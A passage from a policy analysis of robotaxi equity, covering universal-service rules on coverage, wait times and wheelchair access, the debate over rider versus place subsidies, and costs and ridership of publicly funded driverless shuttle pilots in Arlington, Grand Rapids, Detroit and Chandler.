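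| Pay or provide | Fees owed, money spent and rides delivered | Pay a fee that costs less than the service |
| Published trip data | Requests, failures and waits by census tract | Claim that the useful parts are confidential |

#### Coverage

Regulators would first have to choose the area that a universal-service rule covers. If the rule applied only where a company has permission to operate, the company could raise its coverage rate by not seeking permission in poor districts. A fixed region, such as a county, would prevent this. The rule should also measure coverage by population, because a company could cheaply add square miles by including parks and warehouses.

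People inside the zone may still be unable to get a ride. In the outer district of the invented city, a trip takes a car 40 minutes, including time spent driving empty, so one car working around the clock could carry at most 36 passengers a day. If the company sent one car to a district of 50,000 people, the map would show full coverage, but almost nobody could get a ride. The coverage rule therefore needs a waiting-time rule too.

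#### Waiting times

A rule could limit the gap in waiting times between neighborhoods. Suppose the average wait is 4 minutes in the center and 12 in the outer district, and the rule is that no district's average wait may be more than twice another's. Halving a wait takes four times as many idle cars, so the company would need 2.25 times as many in the outer district to cut the wait there to 8 minutes. Or it could remove more than half of the idle cars in the center, which would raise the wait there to 6 minutes. Both changes satisfy the rule, but the second doesn't help riders in the outer district.

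A maximum wait set in minutes avoids this problem but gives companies a reason to refuse distant customers. As disability advocates argued about accessible rides on Uber and Lyft, regulators should judge a company on all requests and count each refusal as a failure. They should also count people who entered a destination and saw no cars available, since those people may never have requested a ride.

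A city could check some of this without the company's help. Obi simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the Bay Area to compare fares and waits, and a regulator could do the same from addresses in each neighborhood. Simulated requests show only the fares and waits the app quotes, so test riders would have to check whether the car comes, much as New York's undercover inspectors did with taxis.

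#### Accessible cars

Requiring a minimum share of cars to have ramps would bring the nearest one closer to wheelchair users, but New York's rules for ride-hailing companies show how a requirement can measure the wrong thing. Companies could comply by sending accessible vehicles on a quarter of all trips, whether or not the passenger needed a ramp. A company could meet that target while a wheelchair user waited an hour. The other way to comply is a better test because it depends on how quickly people who request an accessible vehicle get one.

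A robotaxi rule would also have to define "accessible," because some vans can't take a 388-pound wheelchair. Writing the definition early would help companies build accessibility into driverless vehicles from the start rather than try to retrofit them later, as the National Council on Disability (2025), a federal advisory agency, wants. Smith and Wansley would require every robotaxi to be accessible once that is financially viable. They point out that regulators would no longer need to monitor a separate service for wheelchair users, though people who need a driver's physical help would still be left out. They suggest that, in the meantime, the federal vehicle safety regulator give priority to accessible designs when companies ask for exemptions from its standards, which a robotaxi without a steering wheel may need.

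#### Pay or provide

Access for All uses this design. The fee has to be high enough that a company would rather provide the service than pay it. In New Orleans, a ten-cent fee would have raised $500,000 a year from Uber's trips, while the accessible vans would have cost $800,000. Even if the city had let Uber deduct every dollar it spent on vans from the fee, Uber would have been $300,000 better off paying the fee and running no vans.

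A fee may be acceptable if someone else can use the money to run the vans. A local nonprofit with experience might do it better than a robotaxi company. But where no such provider exists, the fee raises money without providing rides. Regulators should also give companies credit for the rides they provide rather than the money they spend, since an expensive program could reach few people.

#### Published data

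All of these rules depend on data that the companies hold, and a city can see little without it. During the power outage of December 20, 2025, San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, mostly from calls to 311, its non-emergency line. Waymo's own records showed 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

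According to the CPUC transcript, Waymo's lawyer argued at the January 2026 hearing that even the number of cars that had stopped was confidential. Within weeks, the company volunteered the total in written comments. San Francisco still could not see where the cars stopped or for how long, because Waymo claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the CPUC.

Ride-hailing companies have fought for more than a decade over whether the data they report can stay confidential. In August 2025, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2025) was still commenting on how the CPUC should resolve their confidentiality claims over reports going back to 2021. By the time such a dispute ends, the people who had trouble getting a ride may have moved away. The SFMTA wants the commission to list in advance which robotaxi data will be public, so that companies can't restart the dispute with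 every report. A list that included failed ride requests by census tract would help underserved neighborhoods more than one limited to stalled cars, the city's most urgent concern.

#### Rules that come close

The closest American example of a service requirement for robotaxis is Nevada's rule that operators must refer wheelchair users to another provider, but it guarantees a ride only if one is available. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has slightly stronger information requirements. Officials deciding whether to grant a permit for driverless passenger service must consider whether it will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled people. Permit holders must also publish reports on what they do to meet those passengers' needs, but they don't have to carry a minimum number of such passengers.

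### Would a mandate delay the service it is meant to spread?

The companies' best objection to a universal-service mandate is that it would make them launch later, or not at all. If a company has to serve the whole county from the first day, it needs hundreds of cars before it can carry anyone. Poor neighborhoods near downtown, which often get service first, would have to wait. Blind riders would also keep depending on human drivers, some of whom refuse their guide dogs.

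A phased rule would reduce the delay. The duty could start small and grow with the fleet, so that a company with 50 cars could begin downtown and one with 1,000 would have to reach most of the city. Companies accept substantial requirements in markets they care about, as Uber and Lyft did when they stayed in New York under its accessibility rules. A small city has less bargaining power, and a company choosing between Tulsa and Omaha could pick the one without a mandate, though state rules would make that harder.

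Delaying regulation can make it harder. Smith and Wansley argue that governments have a brief chance to act while robotaxis are few and belong to a handful of companies. Once Uber had enough loyal customers, for example, it could enlist them to lobby against local rules.

Safety is a harder objection to coverage rules, because regulators shouldn't force a car onto roads it can't handle. Any such rule needs an exception for places outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. But the company defines that domain, and it could leave out a poor district indefinitely by never doing the engineering needed to serve it. Regulators could ask the company to name the obstacle, such as a freight crossing, and give a date for solving it. They could also compare the excluded roads with similar ones the company already serves elsewhere.

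A mandate that makes only robotaxi companies pay for unprofitable trips could also raise their fares and send some passengers back to private cars or Uber. Smith and Wansley make this point about pollution and congestion taxes, which they would apply to all kinds of vehicles where possible. The same reasoning favors a service fund that Uber, Lyft and robotaxi companies all pay into. Such a fund would also keep any of them from cream-skimming.

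### Help for poor people or for poor places?

Smith and Wansley would rather subsidize low-income riders than service in particular places. They want legislators to adopt a *means-tested* subsidy, available only to people below a certain income, at about the time robotaxis begin to replace lightly used bus lines. A poor rider who loses a $3 bus ride would then have help paying a much higher fare. They accept that cash would give people more choice, but they expect voters to trust a transportation subsidy more.

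The paper's main objection to local *place-based* subsidies is that they encourage sprawl. If the government makes a mile in the distant suburbs as cheap as a mile downtown, more people will move far out and travel long distances. Much of the money would also go to suburban residents who don't need it. The paper allows for exceptions, since cheaper rides might persuade suburban commuters to accept higher parking charges, and a temporary national subsidy might help robotaxis get started in less dense regions.

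Critics of means-tested help answer that a discount is useless where no car will come. In the invented city, a car in the outer district makes nothing on a $12 trip and would need $20 to match what it earns in the center. If the city gives a poor rider an $8 discount, the rider pays $4 and the company still receives $12, so it has no more reason to send a car than before. The discount might bring in enough new riders to cut the empty miles per trip from 6 to 4, but the car would then make $4.50 an hour, compared with $12 in the center.

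If the city instead pays the company an extra $8 for each trip that a low-income person takes in the outer district, those trips become as profitable as trips downtown. This payment combines the two kinds of subsidy because it depends on both the rider's income and the place. The rider still pays the $12 fare, so someone who can't afford it would need the discount as well. American telephone policy already uses both kinds of subsidy. One federal program gives poor households a monthly discount, and another pays companies to serve areas where lines are expensive.

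The sprawl objection is also weaker in some of the places robotaxis leave out. Huntington Park is denser than Redondo Beach or Torrance, which got Waymo service first. Subsidizing rides in Huntington Park would not encourage anyone to build on farmland. A city could limit the subsidy to dense, low-income tracts and to trips of a few miles, and exclude distant suburbs.

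## Publicly funded driverless services

A city that wants driverless service in a neglected district can also buy it. A transit agency signs a contract with a company and decides where the vehicles go, when they run, what riders pay and how many vehicles have ramps. The city doesn't need a new state law, and the company doesn't need to profit from fares.

Disability law is also stricter when a public agency hires a company to run a service. Under Department of Transportation regulations, the agency must make sure the company meets the standards that apply to the agency itself. The agency still has the same duties to wheelchair users if it chooses a contractor whose cars have no ramps.

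How the agency pays the company affects who gets served. If it pays for each ride, the company loses money whenever a car waits in a quiet district, as an ordinary robotaxi company does. If it pays by the hour, the company has no reason to avoid quiet districts, but the agency bears the risk that few people ride. At $100 an hour, a van costs the agency $25 a ride if it carries four riders an hour and $100 a ride if it carries one.

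### Five programs

| Program | Dates | Who could ride, and the fare | Rides | Person at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley Metro and Waymo, Phoenix area | September 2019 to March 2020 | Disabled people and people 65 or over, $3 | Over 1,100 | Yes |
| Arlington, Texas | March 2021 to May 2025 | Anyone, free for students and $3 for most others | 113,108 | Yes |
| Grand Rapids, Minnesota | Since October 2022 | Anyone, free | Over 33,000 | Yes |
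| Detroit | June 2024 to June 2025 | Residents who were disabled or 62 or over, free | Over 4,000 | Yes |
| Chandler, Arizona, and Waymo | Began September 2025 | Anyone, $2 | Not published | No |

Two of the five services have ended because their funding or trial period ran out, and the first trial stopped as the pandemic began. Grand Rapids still has service. A State of Minnesota directory lists an operator on board at all times, although the headline of Perkins (2025), *Rural Minnesota transit system expands service with driverless vehicles*, suggests otherwise.

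The first four programs carried roughly 150,000 riders in all. In early 2026, Waymo provided that many rides in less than three days.

### Waymo rides at close to a bus fare

Valley Metro, the Phoenix area's regional transit agency, began using Waymo cars in August 2018 to take its own employees to and from transit stops, according to the Federal Transit Administration (FTA). In September 2019 it extended the service to members of RideChoice, a program that already subsidized taxi and ride-hailing trips. Members are at least 65 or eligible for *paratransit*, the dial-a-ride service that federal law requires agencies with bus routes to provide for people whose disabilities prevent them from using the buses.

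ASU (2021), which studied the trial, reported that the cars covered 100 square miles of Chandler, Mesa and Tempe and that trips averaged about five miles. Participants preferred the cars to taxis and ride-hailing, according to METRO Magazine's *Riders Prefer AV Technology, New Study Shows* (2021), but people who distrusted the cars or couldn't board one had little reason to sign up.

During the trial, a Waymo employee sat at the wheel but was not allowed to help riders to or from the car, because that would have changed what the researchers were testing. TOMNET's *Valley Metro – Waymo Research Study* explained to participants that they had to reach the curb alone or bring an assistant. The trial was therefore a realistic preview of driverless service, including for people who need physical support to walk.

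Chandler's newer arrangement uses Waymo as a backup for Chandler Flex, the city's minivan service, which takes people around town on weekdays for $2. When the minivans are busy, the app may offer a Waymo instead, at an introductory fare of $1, and the rider can accept or decline (City of Chandler, 2025). This is a sensible use of robotaxis, because the city gets extra cars at busy times without owning them.

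The Waymo option is harder for some Flex customers to use. People without a smartphone can book Flex by phone, but the Waymo ride requires a Waymo account. In 2024, 43 percent of Flex trips began or ended at a school (City of Chandler, *Chandler Flex*, 2024), and younger children can't ride in a Waymo without an adult. The city has not published how many people have used the option or what it pays per ride.

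### Who rode the vans in Arlington, Detroit and Grand Rapids

The other three programs used vehicles from May Mobility, a Michigan company, with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

In Arlington, a city of nearly 400,000 between Dallas and Fort Worth, who rode depended largely on the choice of zone. The vans served one square mile containing downtown and the University of Texas at Arlington. The project was meant to help older people, disabled people and students, but students took 98.5 percent of the rides in the first year, according to FTA's *Arlington Rideshare, Automation, and Payment Integration Demonstration (RAPID) Final Report* (2023). Of the 262 riders who gave their age in a survey, one was 65 or over.

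The same survey found that 74 percent of riders had household incomes under $35,000 and 47 percent had no access to a car. Many students report a low income whatever their parents earn, so these figures are weak evidence that the vans reached poor families elsewhere in Arlington.

The vans also saved many riders little time. The average ride took about 7 minutes, and the average monthly wait ranged from 6 to 15.5 minutes. Someone who walks a mile in 20 minutes could often have arrived about as soon on foot. The vans would have helped people who can't walk far much more, but few of them seem to have ridden.

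Arlington's booking app let riders choose between a May Mobility vehicle and an ordinary van with a driver. Depending on the month, they chose the self-driving one 74 to 93 percent of the time. Price probably explains some of that, since students rode free in the self-driving vehicles, while the ordinary vans cost at least $3.

The project in Grand Rapids, a northern Minnesota town of about 11,000, did better at reaching the people it meant to help. Almost a quarter of residents are 65 or over, and 18 percent are poor, about twice the state's rate. No commercial robotaxi company serves a place like it. According to the state's transportation department (MnDOT, 2025), the project put stops at the doors of four senior homes because some older residents couldn't walk a block. A local call center booked about 14 percent of completed rides for people who couldn't or didn't want to use the app.

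Ridership doubled from 5,685 in 2023 to 11,566 in 2024. But only 891 people booked rides during the 27-month pilot, and more than half of them rode every week. One rider with a brain injury, who had stopped going to therapy and doctor's appointments because the bus was unpredictable, wrote that the vans had made six appointments possible.

Detroit's service reached fewer people. Its three vehicles, two of them wheelchair-accessible, served 128 stops in an 11-square-mile area in the southeast of the city. More than 600 people enrolled but only 150 rode, according to City of Detroit's *As Accessibili-D AV mobility shuttle nears end of successful 1-year trial* (2025). Together they took about 11 rides a day, or fewer than four per vehicle. Riders gave the service an average of five stars, but their ratings don't explain why the other enrollees never rode.

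#### Why wheelchair users rode in one town and not in another

Arlington's self-driving program had an accessible vehicle from the first day, but no member of the public took a wheelchair ride in it during the first year. About 5 percent of rides on the city's ordinary vans used an accessible vehicle in the same period. The same share of the self-driving program's 28,140 rides would have been about 1,400.

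The campus had a young population, and the pandemic kept many disabled people at home. The vehicle was also a problem. Other riders traveled in Lexus SUVs, while wheelchair users got a small Polaris shuttle that could take only one passenger. The university's wheelchair basketball team tried it and asked for a vehicle like everyone else's that they could ride in together. The Toyota minivans that replaced both models in 2022 could carry wheelchair users and other passengers together.

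By May 2024, the goMARTI self-driving shuttle in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, had carried more than 10,000 riders and given over 750 wheelchair-accessible rides (University of Minnesota's *The goMARTI Self-Driving Shuttle Pilot Program*). An operator loaded and secured every wheelchair.

The operators also drove the vans themselves when the temperature fell below 0°F, because one of the sensors stopped working. They made left turns across oncoming traffic too. The service closed on only five days in 2024, despite the Minnesota winter. Without an operator and a steering wheel in each van, it would have closed more often, which would have most affected people with no other transportation.

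### What a ride costs

Arlington is the best place to compare costs, because the same city also pays for dial-a-ride and ordinary on-demand vans. Its self-driving program had $1.7 million for the first year and $4,538,552 for later service, according to City of Arlington's *FY26 Adopted Budget*. That totals $6,238,552, or about $55 for each of its 113,108 rides. The cost per ride may be a little lower, because part of the $1.7 million was in-kind help rather than cash (City of Arlington's *FY 2022 Adopted Budget*). The costs below for the city's other services come from City of Arlington's *Arlington Transportation Services FY2025 Performance*.

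| Service | Money | Rides | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit's self-driving shuttles | $2.4 million | 4,000 | $600 |
| Grand Rapids, at 2024 ridership | $4 million a year | 11,566 | $346 |
| Arlington's self-driving vans | $6.2 million | 113,108 | $55 |
| Arlington's dial-a-ride | $4.4 million | 141,634 | $31 |
| Arlington's ordinary on-demand vans | $8.3 million | 497,619 | $17 |

The Grand Rapids figure is based on the roughly $12 million that MnDOT expected for three more years of service. Some of that will pay for electric vehicles, research and service to neighboring towns, so the cost per ride should fall if many more people ride. But to match the cost per ride of Arlington's dial-a-ride, the program would need about 129,000 rides a year, or more than 11 per resident.

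Detroit's $2.4 million contract would have paid for about 77,000 dial-a-ride trips at Arlington's price. Dial-a-ride may cost more in Detroit, but even at $100 a trip the money would have bought 24,000, six times as many as the shuttles provided.

Arlington's dial-a-ride is also fairly cheap. The national average was $32.74 a trip in 2012, or more than $45 in today's dollars, up from $13.76 in 1999, according to FTA's *Accessible Transit Services for All*. Arlington's self-driving vans therefore cost somewhat more than typical dial-a-ride, but they mostly carried students on short trips, while dial-a-ride carries people who need more help and often travel farther.

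#### Compared with a nearly empty bus

American agencies spend very roughly $170 to run a bus for an hour. The cost per ride depends almost entirely on how many people get on:

| Riders per hour | Cost per ride |
|---|---|
| 2 | $85 |
| 4 | $42.50 |
| 10 | $17 |
| 20 | $8.50 |

Arlington's self-driving vans would cost less per rider than a bus carrying three riders an hour but more than one carrying four. A city might reasonably replace its emptiest bus routes with vans, but moving passengers from a route with 20 riders an hour into vans would cost several times as much as keeping the bus.

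#### What removing the operator would save

Most of the hoped-for savings would come from not having to pay a driver. Streetsblog's *AVs Can Do More Than Just Serve People Who Can Afford A Cab*, an opinion piece from June 2026, argues that agencies cut early-morning and suburban routes mainly because of staffing costs, and that a 5 a.m. bus on a quiet route becomes affordable without a driver.

The argument that driverless service costs less is sound for buses. If the driver accounts for $70 of the $170 hourly cost of running a bus, and the bus carries four riders an hour, removing the driver cuts the cost of a ride from $42.50 to $25. Paying remote supervisors would offset some of that saving.

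For the small pilots, however, the operator is only a small part of the cost. The Grand Rapids vans carried 1.3 riders per service hour over the whole pilot. If an operator costs $35 an hour, that adds about $27 to each ride, and without the operator a ride would still cost more than $300. The operator also straps in wheelchairs, so a program for disabled riders can't get the full savings from driverless vehicles and still provide the help that many of its riders need.

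A few public shuttle services are testing driverless vehicles on short, fixed routes. In June 2026, Atlanta began a 12-month pilot of a free shuttle on a 2-mile route with four stops, connecting a rail station to a walking and cycling trail (Megginson 2026, *Atlanta launches autonomous transit shuttle service*). The shuttles run without drivers, according to WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026).

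Jacksonville's automated NAVI shuttle service carried only 15,200 passengers in its first year, or about 42 a day, according to METRO Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026). Its vehicles drove about four miles for each passenger.

#### Buying individual rides

Paying for individual Waymo rides might already save an agency money. Suppose an agency provides 50,000 dial-a-ride trips a year to people who could board an ordinary car without help. Each trip costs $31, and the rider pays $3, so the agency spends $1.4 million. If it instead bought robotaxi rides at $20 each, about Waymo's average fare in the Bay Area, and riders still paid $3, it would spend $17 a trip and save $550,000 a year.

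The savings would shrink if people traveled more, which is likely when a car comes in minutes and nobody has to book ahead. At about 82,000 trips, the agency would spend as much as before. Riders would benefit, but a city council that had expected savings might limit the number of trips. The agency would also need to keep dial-a-ride for everyone who can't use a robotaxi, and the cost of each dial-a-ride trip would probably rise, since the remaining riders need the most help.

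### Who makes the case for these contracts

Much of the enthusiasm for these services comes from companies that sell them. Via, whose software dispatches the vehicles in Arlington, Chandler and Grand Rapids, and Waymo presented the Chandler arrangement as easy for other cities to copy, METRO Magazine reported. Via and May Mobility also helped the city and the university prepare the official evaluation of the Arlington program. Two of the five people credited with the Grand Rapids report work for May Mobility, and another works for the consulting firm that managed the project.

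The evaluations' counts of rides and accidents are probably reliable, since the cities have the same data. The evaluations' conclusions need more caution. For example, the Arlington evaluation calls the first year a success at increasing access, although hardly any older riders and no members of the public who use wheelchairs had taken part.

The Grand Rapids team more candidly concluded that the on-demand rides, rather than the automation, were the most successful part of the project. That conclusion is more convincing because it doesn't favor May Mobility, which sells the automation. It also suggests that a town with limited money could get most of the benefit from ordinary accessible vans, a call center and stops at the entrances riders need.

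### When the grant ends

So far these programs have taken little money directly from buses, because most of their funding came from grants for new technology that agencies couldn't have spent on regular service. The local share is less clearly separate from bus funding. In Grand Rapids, local sources, including the city's general fund and the county's pandemic relief money, paid at least half the cost of the first phase.

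A driverless service starts to compete with buses for city money when its grant runs out and the city has to decide whether to pay for it. The $4 million a year that Grand Rapids expected would pay for about 23,500 hours of bus service, or four buses running 16 hours a day. A town of 11,000 is unlikely to spend that much on vans that carry about 32 people a day.

Arlington's vans stopped on May 30, 2025, when the second round of funding ended. Its ordinary on-demand vans kept running, so students lost a free ride but still had another service. Detroit's riders stood to lose more. The city promised disabled riders other service from its transportation department until the shuttles returned, which it hoped would be late that year. It did not mention riders who had qualified only because they were 62 or older, and it is unclear whether the shuttles came back.

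KAXE's *GoMARTI party celebrates launch of expanded rural autonomous transit* (2025) reported that Grand Rapids celebrated goMARTI's expansion on October 23, 2025. By the time the Star Tribune reported more than 33,000 rides, 94 percent of the service's riders were repeat customers. Its three years of funding should last until about 2028. MnDOT has warned that ending a service people depend on, without a plan or a clear explanation, can damage a community's trust. It made finding permanent funding one of the main tasks of the new phase.
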